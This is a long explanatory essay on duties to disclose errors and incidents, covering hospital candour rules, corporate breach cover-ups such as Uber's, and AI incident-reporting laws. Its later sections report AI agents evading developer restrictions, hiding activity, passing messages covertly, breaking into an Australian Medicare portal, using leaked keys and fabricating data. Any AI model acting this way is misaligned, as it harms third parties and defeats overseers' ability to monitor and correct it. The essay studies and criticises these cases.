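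Weak penalties are one possible reason. The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the duty, can issue warnings, restrict or close a provider, and prosecute. Its first prosecution under the duty, in 2020, ended in a fine of £1,600 plus costs for University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust, which admitted failing to tell a family promptly what had happened before a 91-year-old woman died. A fine that small won't sway a hospital that fears a large claim, although the embarrassment of a public prosecution may matter more than the money. To find out how many patients are told about errors, the commission could read a random sample of charts and ask those patients what the hospital told them.

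The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, now before Parliament, would create a wider duty. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium crush in which 97 Liverpool fans died. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a delay over how it would apply to the intelligence services (Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

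The bill's duty is owed to investigators, not directly to patients. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), public bodies and officials would have to tell a public inquiry or coroner's investigation if they thought they had relevant information, and then supply whatever it asked for. Failing to comply could be a crime. A separate offence would cover officials who mislead the public, and bereaved families would get legal aid at inquests that involve public bodies. Later regulations could extend the duty to other kinds of investigation.

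The bill was still in the House of Lords in late November 2026, and the latest Lords version dates from 21 October (UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*). ExecProsec's campaign piece *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law* gives 7 December as the expected date of a vote on whether to extend the offence of misleading the public to members of both Houses, whom the bill exempts.

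If the bill passes and a coroner investigates a death in an emergency department, an NHS hospital would have to volunteer that software had ranked the patient. But if the patient survives, there is no inquest, so the family depends on the older duty.

### When the error came from an AI tool

Only the hospital can realistically tell the triage patient what happened. The developer may not know the patient's name, and in most cases shouldn't. The nurse on duty may know that the patient waited too long but not that the software ignored a sign of bleeding. Patients seldom notice this kind of error, and doctors in Gallagher's study were least willing to name the errors that patients seldom notice. It also resembles the non-surgical errors for which apology laws backfired. A hospital that discloses an AI error should therefore have an offer of compensation ready.

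The hospital can tell the patient about the error before it knows why the software failed. England's duty of candour requires the provider to share what it knows now and the results of further enquiries later. It can say on the first day that a computer wrongly ranked the patient as low priority and that the hospital has asked the supplier for an explanation.

The hospital's contract with the supplier may restrict what it can tell the patient. Makers of electronic health records used to forbid hospitals to share screenshots or discuss faults, until a 2020 US federal rule barred makers of certified products from restricting what customers said about safety and usability. That rule might not cover a triage product. In England, a contract can't excuse a hospital from its duty of candour, but a confidentiality clause could still discourage it from showing the patient the supplier's test results.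 Elsewhere, a hospital that tells the patient everything may risk a claim for breach of contract.

Hospitals can avoid that choice by settling the terms before they buy. The contract should let the hospital tell patients, regulators and other users about any suspected fault, and should require the developer to preserve the relevant logs and explain them by a fixed date. The hospital should also check its insurance, because some liability policies bar policyholders from admitting fault without the insurer's consent. Michigan didn't face this problem because it owned its insurer.

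If the hospital compensates the patient and then recovers the money from the developer, the two firms will probably sign their own settlement. The patient isn't a party to it and, once paid, has little reason to ask about it, so its confidentiality clause could hide the fault from every other hospital. A rule that protects only patients' complaints wouldn't cover this settlement. California's ban has another gap, because it protects complaints to the boards that license health workers but not to the medical device regulator, which most needs to hear about faulty software.

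One fault in a model may have affected hundreds of earlier patients. Once the developer confirms that the software underrates internal bleeding, the hospital has to search its old records for patients the software ranked too low and decide whom to tell. Some will have recovered without lasting harm and may not welcome the news. Those whose injuries got worse because treatment was delayed have the same claim to an explanation as the patient whose case revealed the fault. The hospital can't find them unless it kept the software's rankings.

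## Requiring companies to reveal security breaches

Customers rarely notice when a hacker copies their records. If a stranger later takes out a loan in a customer's name, the customer can't tell which company lost the data. Legislators have required companies to disclose such breaches since 2003, so there is much more experience with these duties than with any duty to report AI incidents. Companies have also had time to learn how to avoid disclosing breaches.

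### How Uber hid a breach

In October 2016, hackers got into a private GitHub account where Uber stored code. They found login keys in the code and used them to download records from Uber's cloud storage. The records covered 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a very similar breach from 2014.

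Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about how the company protected its data. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court's opinion in his case, describes how Sullivan and a group of colleagues hid a new breach. They paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which was meant to reward researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the break-in as research. They first signed with pseudonyms, but Uber worked out who they were and had them sign again with their real names. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the company's top lawyer.

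Uber and the hackers could each ruin the other by talking, which made the agreement stable. The drivers and customers would have wanted to know about the breach, but they had no idea it had happened. The silence also harmed other companies. According to the prosecutors, both hackers went on to break into other technology companies after Uber failed to report them.

Uber kept the hack secret for about a year. In the autumn of 2017 it hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data, and left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. In 2018 Uber paid the American states $148 million to settle their claims, or about $2.60 for each person affected.

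A new chief executive loses less by disclosing an old incident, because the blame falls on someone else, while staying silent makes the newcomer part of the cover-up. Syria's new government likewise admitted to the reactor that Assad had denied for years. The sale of a company can also lead to disclosure. Yahoo's security staff knew in 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company told the public only in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon then cut its price by $350 million.

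Regulators could make more use of leadership changes by requiring every new chief executive to certify, after about six months, that the company has no unreported breaches. That would give new chief executives a reason to ask awkward questions. The requirement would be less effective when the new chief executive comes from inside the company and helped keep a breach secret.

### The conviction of Joseph Sullivan

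A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025)). On appeal, he argued that the nondisclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. The appeals court rejected that argument in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)).

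The conviction should worry any executive who is thinking of buying a hacker's silence, but it doesn't make hiding a breach a crime in every case. The obstruction charge depended on the FTC investigation already under way. Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court didn't decide that point, because Uber admitted that it had such a duty and the judges were sure the jury had found that Sullivan caused Uber to violate it. An executive whose company had no duty to speak would be much harder to convict.

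### Who must tell whom

California's breach notification law took effect on 1 July 2003. A company must tell California residents if someone has acquired certain unencrypted personal data about them, such as a name together with a social security number. Early in 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians to say that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states asked why their residents had received no letters, and ChoicePoint then notified about 110,000 more people. Other states soon began to copy the law, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018. There is still no general federal equivalent, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

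The SEC, the US securities regulator, added a duty to investors in 2023. A listed company must publicly describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the four days don't start until it does.

The newest disclosure laws cover ransom payments. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files, and often copy them, then demand money. Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required many businesses to report any ransom they pay. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report ransom payments and serious incidents.

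| | California's breach law | SEC rule | Australian ransom rule | US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone acquires unencrypted personal data | The company decides that an incident is material | A business with turnover above A$3 million, or an operator of critical infrastructure, pays a ransom | A serious incident or a ransom payment |
| Deadline | 30 days from discovery since January 2026, and previously "without unreasonable delay" | Four business days after the decision | 72 hours after the payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
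| Recipient | The people affected, and the state attorney general if there are more than 500 | The public | The government, in confidence | The federal cybersecurity agency, in confidence |
| Penalty | Lawsuits by injured customers | SEC fines and lawsuits by investors | A$19,800 when the rule began, and up to five times that for a company | A subpoena, then punishment for contempt of court if the company ignores it |

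California's law mainly requires companies to notify people, the SEC's rule requires public disclosure, and the two ransom rules require reports. A company might have to do all three after a single attack. Penalties also vary by state. Florida, for example, can fine a company up to $500,000 for notifying people late.

The American infrastructure rule is well behind schedule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed it in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025), but was still holding town halls to gather opinions in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA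 Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer organisations and fit better with other federal rules. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

A ransomware gang usually offers its victim a key to unlock the files and a promise not to publish them. If the company must tell its customers anyway, the promise is worth less, and the company has less reason to pay. A confidential report to the government doesn't have this effect, because the company can still pay to keep the breach secret from everyone else. Officials may therefore learn a lot about ransom payments from the Australian rule without payment becoming less attractive to companies.

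### Whether notification reduces harm

States adopted breach disclosure laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches accounted for at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction in all identity theft would be about 2% (0.35 × 6.1%).

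This effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. But the method may also understate the benefit. A company that has to write to its customers in California may write to all its customers, so people in states without a law benefit too and the difference between states shrinks. A letter about a breach may also prompt someone to check their accounts and complain to the FTC about a theft they would otherwise have missed.

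A newer study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), is less favourable. It found neither fewer breaches nor less misuse of stolen data, two benefits that supporters had promised, even after allowing more time for the laws to work or looking separately at different kinds of law and company. But a notification law also brings more breaches to light, which could hide a real fall in the number of breaches.

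Breach disclosure laws let people protect themselves, and they created most of the public record that researchers now study, but they can't be justified by a large drop in crime. They may do little to improve security because the notices give other companies almost no information about what went wrong. A letter offering a year of free credit monitoring is of some use to a customer, but it won't help another company find the same flaw in its own systems.

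### Saying as little as possible

A company can often decide that an incident falls outside the duty to disclose. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed private data from as many as 500,000 accounts to outside app developers. It fixed the flaw and told nobody. Google said it had found no evidence of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it couldn't rule out earlier misuse. Its lawyers had warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators' interest, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which revealed the flaw that October.

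The notification laws generally apply when somebody has obtained data, so a flaw that might have exposed it didn't clearly trigger them. Shareholders instead sued the parent company, Alphabet, accusing it of fraudulently concealing the problem. The Supreme Court refused to stop the case (Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit* (2022)), and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. A company that keeps few logs can truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm, so requiring disclosure only when there is such evidence rewards companies for not looking. Legislators can address this by requiring companies to keep logs for a minimum period, or by presuming that someone took the data unless the company can show otherwise.

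The SEC's test of materiality leaves even more room for judgement. A theft that is disastrous for 10,000 patients may not matter much to investors in a large hospital chain, and the company may then lawfully leave it out of its filings. Companies can also take a long time to decide whether a breach is material, since the disclosure deadline runs from that decision. The share-price evidence on withheld attacks suggests that companies tend to withhold the worse ones, which investors most want to hear about.

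Other companies disclose a breach but describe it so vaguely that readers learn little. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier. Unisys, a technology company, paid $4 million for describing the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew of two. Avaya, which makes communications software, paid $1 million for disclosing that hackers had reached a limited number of emails without mentioning that they had also reached at least 145 files. The SEC brought these cases under older rules against misleading investors, which apply whether or not an incident meets the four-day rule's test.

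### Investigations that leave no report

Companies can also make sure they have little to disclose. In American law, attorney-client privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court, and a related rule protects documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. If a company's outside lawyers hire the technical investigators after a breach, both protections may extend to what the investigators find. This is one reason lawyers now run so many of these investigations. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security company CrowdStrike carried out in 2020, according to figures cited in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

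Schwarcz and his colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers who handled breaches said they always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list every mistake.

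Many of the lawyers blamed two court decisions, from 2020 and 2021, that required the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to give investigators' reports to people who were suing them. One lawyer had received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One decision, but in at most 25% afterwards. The courts had meant to give the plaintiffs evidence, but their decisions led lawyers to have fewer reports written.

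When investigators do write a report, the lawyers usually edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing over whether the report could call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations, because a company that receives nine and follows three will look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

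That fear is reasonable, but the result is bad for security. A company's own engineers may never receive a full account of how the hackers got in. Insurers can't learn which defences work, and regulators and police may get only a phone call. The written reports that exist also give a distorted picture, because lawyers are more willing to commission them when the company had good defences or the breach affected nobody. Anyone who studied only these reports would conclude that careless companies rarely suffer breaches.

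Interviews can't show how common these practices are, and Schwarcz and colleagues don't claim they can. But the researchers spoke to lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, and the investigators independently described the same change. The lawyers' admissions were also unflattering, so they probably weren't exaggerating.

Under the study's proposal, work done in response to a breach would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that investigators could write frankly. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. I expect companies would try to keep as much as possible confidential, so legislators would have to specify exactly which facts must be disclosed, such as how and when the attackers got in and which protections failed.

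The triage software's error could leave an equally thin record. If the hospital's lawyers hire the experts who examine the error and ask them to report by telephone, the next hospital will have no written report to read, even if someone later forces the first hospital to open its files.

### When the criminals disclose the breach

Since late 2019, ransomware gangs have run leak sites, where they name victims who won't pay and publish their stolen files. Journalists and researchers watch these sites, and a company sometimes has to admit to a breach because its documents are already online. The gangs are unusually well-informed sources because they hold the evidence, and they have no reputation to protect by staying silent.

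Leak sites give a skewed picture, though, because victims who pay quickly may never appear on them. Gangs also exaggerate what they have stolen and sometimes name companies they never attacked. The FBI got a better measure, but for only one gang, when it spent about seven months inside the Hive gang's computer network before shutting it down in January 2023. It could see whom Hive had attacked, and its director said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement.

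In a complaint to the SEC in November 2023, a gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat said that it had broken into MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, and that the company had failed to disclose the breach within four business days. The gang posted a copy of the complaint on its leak site. It had misread the law, because the four-day rule didn't take effect until December and would have applied only if MeridianLink had decided that the incident was material. MeridianLink said that it had contained the attack and that the disruption was minimal.

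A disclosure duty can give criminals another threat to make. A company that has missed its deadline has more to lose from exposure, so it may pay more to avoid it. The threat works only against companies that have broken the rule, so a company can remove it by reporting on time. A regulator should treat a gang's complaint as a lead to check, and should judge the company by when it learned of the breach, not by when the gang published.

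Paying doesn't reliably buy silence either. In 2024 the same gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but a second gang then claimed to have the data and demanded more money. Uber's hackers stayed silent for a year, but Uber knew their real names and could have sent them to prison.

### Limits on what agencies may do with a report

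A company that has just been breached may want the government's technical help but fear that whatever it says will lead to a lawsuit or a fine. In 2021 Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company whose lawyers had slowed its cooperation. After two weeks the agency could still offer it only generic advice, and three months later attackers got into the company's network again.

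Australia responded with a limited-use rule for ransom reports. Agencies may use a report to help the victim, warn others or pursue the criminals, but not to investigate or penalise the company that sent it, except for a crime or a breach of the reporting duty itself. This protection is weaker than the immunity that pilots can earn by reporting their mistakes, because a regulator can still punish the company for poor security if it proves the case with other evidence.

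The American infrastructure law contains a similar rule and adds a useful incentive. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they have only because a company reported it to CISA. But if the company stays silent and CISA has to issue a subpoena, the agency may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors. A company that expects CISA to find out therefore has a reason to report the breach first.

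Companies have some reason to doubt such promises. After hackers broke into the law firm Covington & Burling, the SEC demanded the names of clients whose information the hackers might have seen, and in 2023 a court ordered the firm to name seven. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) describe the SEC's demand as a sharp break with how the federal government had treated cybercrime victims. The SEC had a legitimate reason to find out whether anyone had traded on stolen information, but other firms may have learned from the case to tell the government less.

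Protection can also lapse. A 2015 American law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. By November it was again due to expire within weeks, and three dozen business groups were asking for a ten-year extension (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A cautious lawyer won't advise a client to rely on protection that may have expired before the next attack.

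The main objection to limited-use rules is that they weaken enforcement. A careless company could put its worst failures in a report and then argue that any later investigation grew out of it. Regulators might drop good cases to avoid that argument, which would leave customers worse off. The risk depends on how far the protection extends. If it covers only the report, the regulator can still demand the company's logs and interview its staff. If it also covers everything the regulator finds by following up the report, a company could shield years of negligence by filing one report at the right time. Legislators should choose the narrower version and state explicitly that it does not protect records that existed before the report.

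The narrower version will persuade fewer companies to report, since their lawyers will point out that reporting shows the regulator where to look. That is probably acceptable when reporting is compulsory, because the penalty for silence can make up for the weaker incentive. Australia's penalty is too small to do this well. A company that has just paid a ransom of A$1 million to keep an attack quiet would risk a fine of at most about A$99,000 for not reporting it.

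Limited use also fits badly with public disclosure. Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the four-day rule, partly because it conflicts with confidential reporting, according to LexBlog. They have a point during an attack, when other criminals can learn from a public filing that the company is vulnerable. The rule already allows a delay if the attorney general finds a serious risk to public safety or national security, but few companies will meet that test. Abolishing the rule would go too far, because companies could then choose when to tell investors. A short, fixed delay while the company contains the attack, with a confidential report due in the meantime, would solve most of the problem.

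## Requiring developers to report AI incidents

Breach laws mostly apply once someone has taken personal data. An AI system can do harm without taking any, so legislators needed another trigger for reporting AI incidents, and they have mostly chosen deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe. These triggers leave out many incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board and broke into an Australian government health portal, and no law on AI incidents clearly required the company to disclose either incident.

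### The duties in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which only the largest models need. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The law recognises four:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
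- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar, but it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state does (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Auditors might find unreported incidents in a developer's logs, so the audits could reduce concealment more than a shorter deadline would.

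There is no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and a proposal that would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Like the whistleblower bill, both will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report "serious incidents" since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A similar duty for "high-risk" systems was due to start in August 2026, but amendments passed this year postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as triaging emergency patients, and in August 2028 for AI built into products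 that already have their own safety laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers, and deployers that notice an incident |
| What counts | The four critical safety incidents | Much the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The same |
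| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office | A national regulator |
| What the public learns | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report | Nothing by right | Nothing by right |
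| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each country within limits in the Act |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for what counts as "undue delay" for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a company has between two and 15 days to make its first report, depending on severity. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years. The code also has a deadline for serious security breaches.

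China's rules cover many more companies than the American laws do, but they mainly concern what a model is allowed to say. Since 2023, providers of generative AI there have had to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

None of the American or EU duties in the table requires the developer to tell the affected party.

### Did anyone have to report the German wiki?

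The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force when OpenAI's agents filled the wiki with posts. California's was, but nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the incidents it requires developers to report. Deception comes closer, because the agents shared ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions and mask what they were doing. But the law only counts deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which it defines as harm on a very large scale. OpenAI could reasonably say that swapping research answers on a dormant website showed no such risk. Someone else could argue that legislators were worried about precisely this kind of case, in which large numbers of agents cooperate against their developer's rules. The developer makes that judgement first, in private, and nobody can challenge it without knowing about the incident.

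Other American laws did not help either. The securities rule on breaches covers listed companies, and OpenAI was not listed. State breach laws cover personal data. Merken and Scarcella point out that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

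OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 7 September, three days after the story broke, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Neither side seems to have said when OpenAI filed the report or what it contained. If OpenAI filed in July, the confidential channel worked as intended, and a regulator knew about the wiki weeks before the public did. But if it filed in September, it told the regulator only when the press was about to publish the story.

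Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI to file. The code of practice doesn't settle the question, since its deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages "fits neither category cleanly", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI may have filed simply as a precaution against a fine of 3% of turnover.

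But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the same company, OpenAI, had sent no formal report about a security incident named after RubyGems, an online library of code, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be for reporting to be required. With a threshold this vague, what a company reports depends largely on how cautious its lawyers are at the time.

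In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, the requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

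Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. One likely reason is that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these agents were being tested. However, the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a test in which agents broke into somebody else's computers is hard to describe as confined to the laboratory.

Even a prompt report to the Commission would not have helped the people who run the wiki, because they would have learned nothing from it.

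### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching how much the Australian government spends on medicines. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password and took both public and unpublished data.

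In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages in parliament, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them. The table combines that account with dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

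| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | It confirms the flaw and tells the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
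| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 22 September | Officials ask OpenAI for details and get a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI's notice was a five-paragraph email, sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, that arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday. The agency checked that inbox once a day and missed the email on Thursday, so nobody opened it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, the security team began testing whether the flaw was real, while colleagues tightened the agency's defences. Analysts worked overnight, and the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

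So far this looks like an agency dealing with an email from a stranger, but the following week is harder to explain. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia didn't ask for details until 22 September. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Their next actions fit better with wanting to get the facts straight before journalists called than with wanting to hide the breach. The government services minister, Katy Gallagher, said officials hadn't been confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on the 22nd, and Albanese made the breach public two days later. The government released these documents itself, so they aren't independent evidence, but they contain no sign of a plan to stay silent.

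OpenAI took 54 of the 97 days to find the break-in and another 29 to send the email. The Australian side took the remaining 14. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a full account after finishing its investigation, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

A reporting law would have helped only somewhat. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia could have heard by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in, because a reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the incident. The American laws wouldn't have applied even if the agent had attacked a California agency, since it hurt nobody and, according to OpenAI, reached no patient records. Australia has no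 law on AI incidents, though its government plans one for 2027. An inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies missed the break-in.

Two additions to a reporting law would have saved more time. The law could require developers to search their test logs at fixed intervals, since OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look back. It could also count notice as given only when a responsible person at the affected organisation has acknowledged it, so an email to a public inbox would not be enough on its own.

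### OpenAI's framework for disclosure

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The first four belonged to an industry group whose members had agreed to tell one another about threats and flaws, but it was unclear how they used the agreement. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 in response to California's law and the EU code, and included a section on critical safety incidents.

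In September, after the wiki story, OpenAI went further and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that the staff put each case on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and have no fixed limit. Employees who think the company is wrong to keep a case quiet can appeal to senior leadership.

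OpenAI published six cases along with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between sources.
- A model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys and tried to use throwaway email accounts. When it still couldn't find the company earnings it had been asked for, it made them up.
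- On two occasions, models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models that should have been working separately passed requests and answers to each other through an internal software store.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although they had instructions to use only local files.

This is much more than any law required, and several of the cases would embarrass the company. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the summaries or the internal message-passing. But the earliest case dates from October 2025, so its disclosure took about 11 months. The new time limits won't prevent another such delay if nobody flags the case.

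The slow track is the weak point because it is the only one without a deadline. OpenAI says this track will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties, and that legal and security obligations can delay the details. Delay is reasonable while the third party is still fixing a flaw, but in these cases both organisations may also prefer silence. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. If it had promised to do so within, say, 30 days, without naming the third party or describing the flaw, the third party would have been just as safe.

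OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident and hears its own employees' appeals. For *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) spoke to two people who described the company's investigation as locked down and shaped by lawyers. OpenAI has denied that its lawyers discouraged deeper investigation. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Axios that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards, and hoped the framework would inform future rules. Regulators could build on the framework by making the six- and 12-day time limits binding and hearing the appeals themselves.

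### More than 100 notices

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or made its services less available. It also sends one if it can't tell whether the data involved was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that the organisation suffered a breach.

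These notices come from a search of about 50 petabytes of logs. OpenAI is working back through them month by month, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. After a broad first search, AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and then people examine what is left. After one month, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack but expected to send more notices.

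OpenAI publicly describes most of the cases only by type: getting past access controls, using leaked credentials, injecting commands, reaching a system's inner workings, and posting on other people's websites. It has named the four Australian bodies it notified, including Services Australia, in an account of what happened there. It lets the others it notified decide whether to identify themselves.

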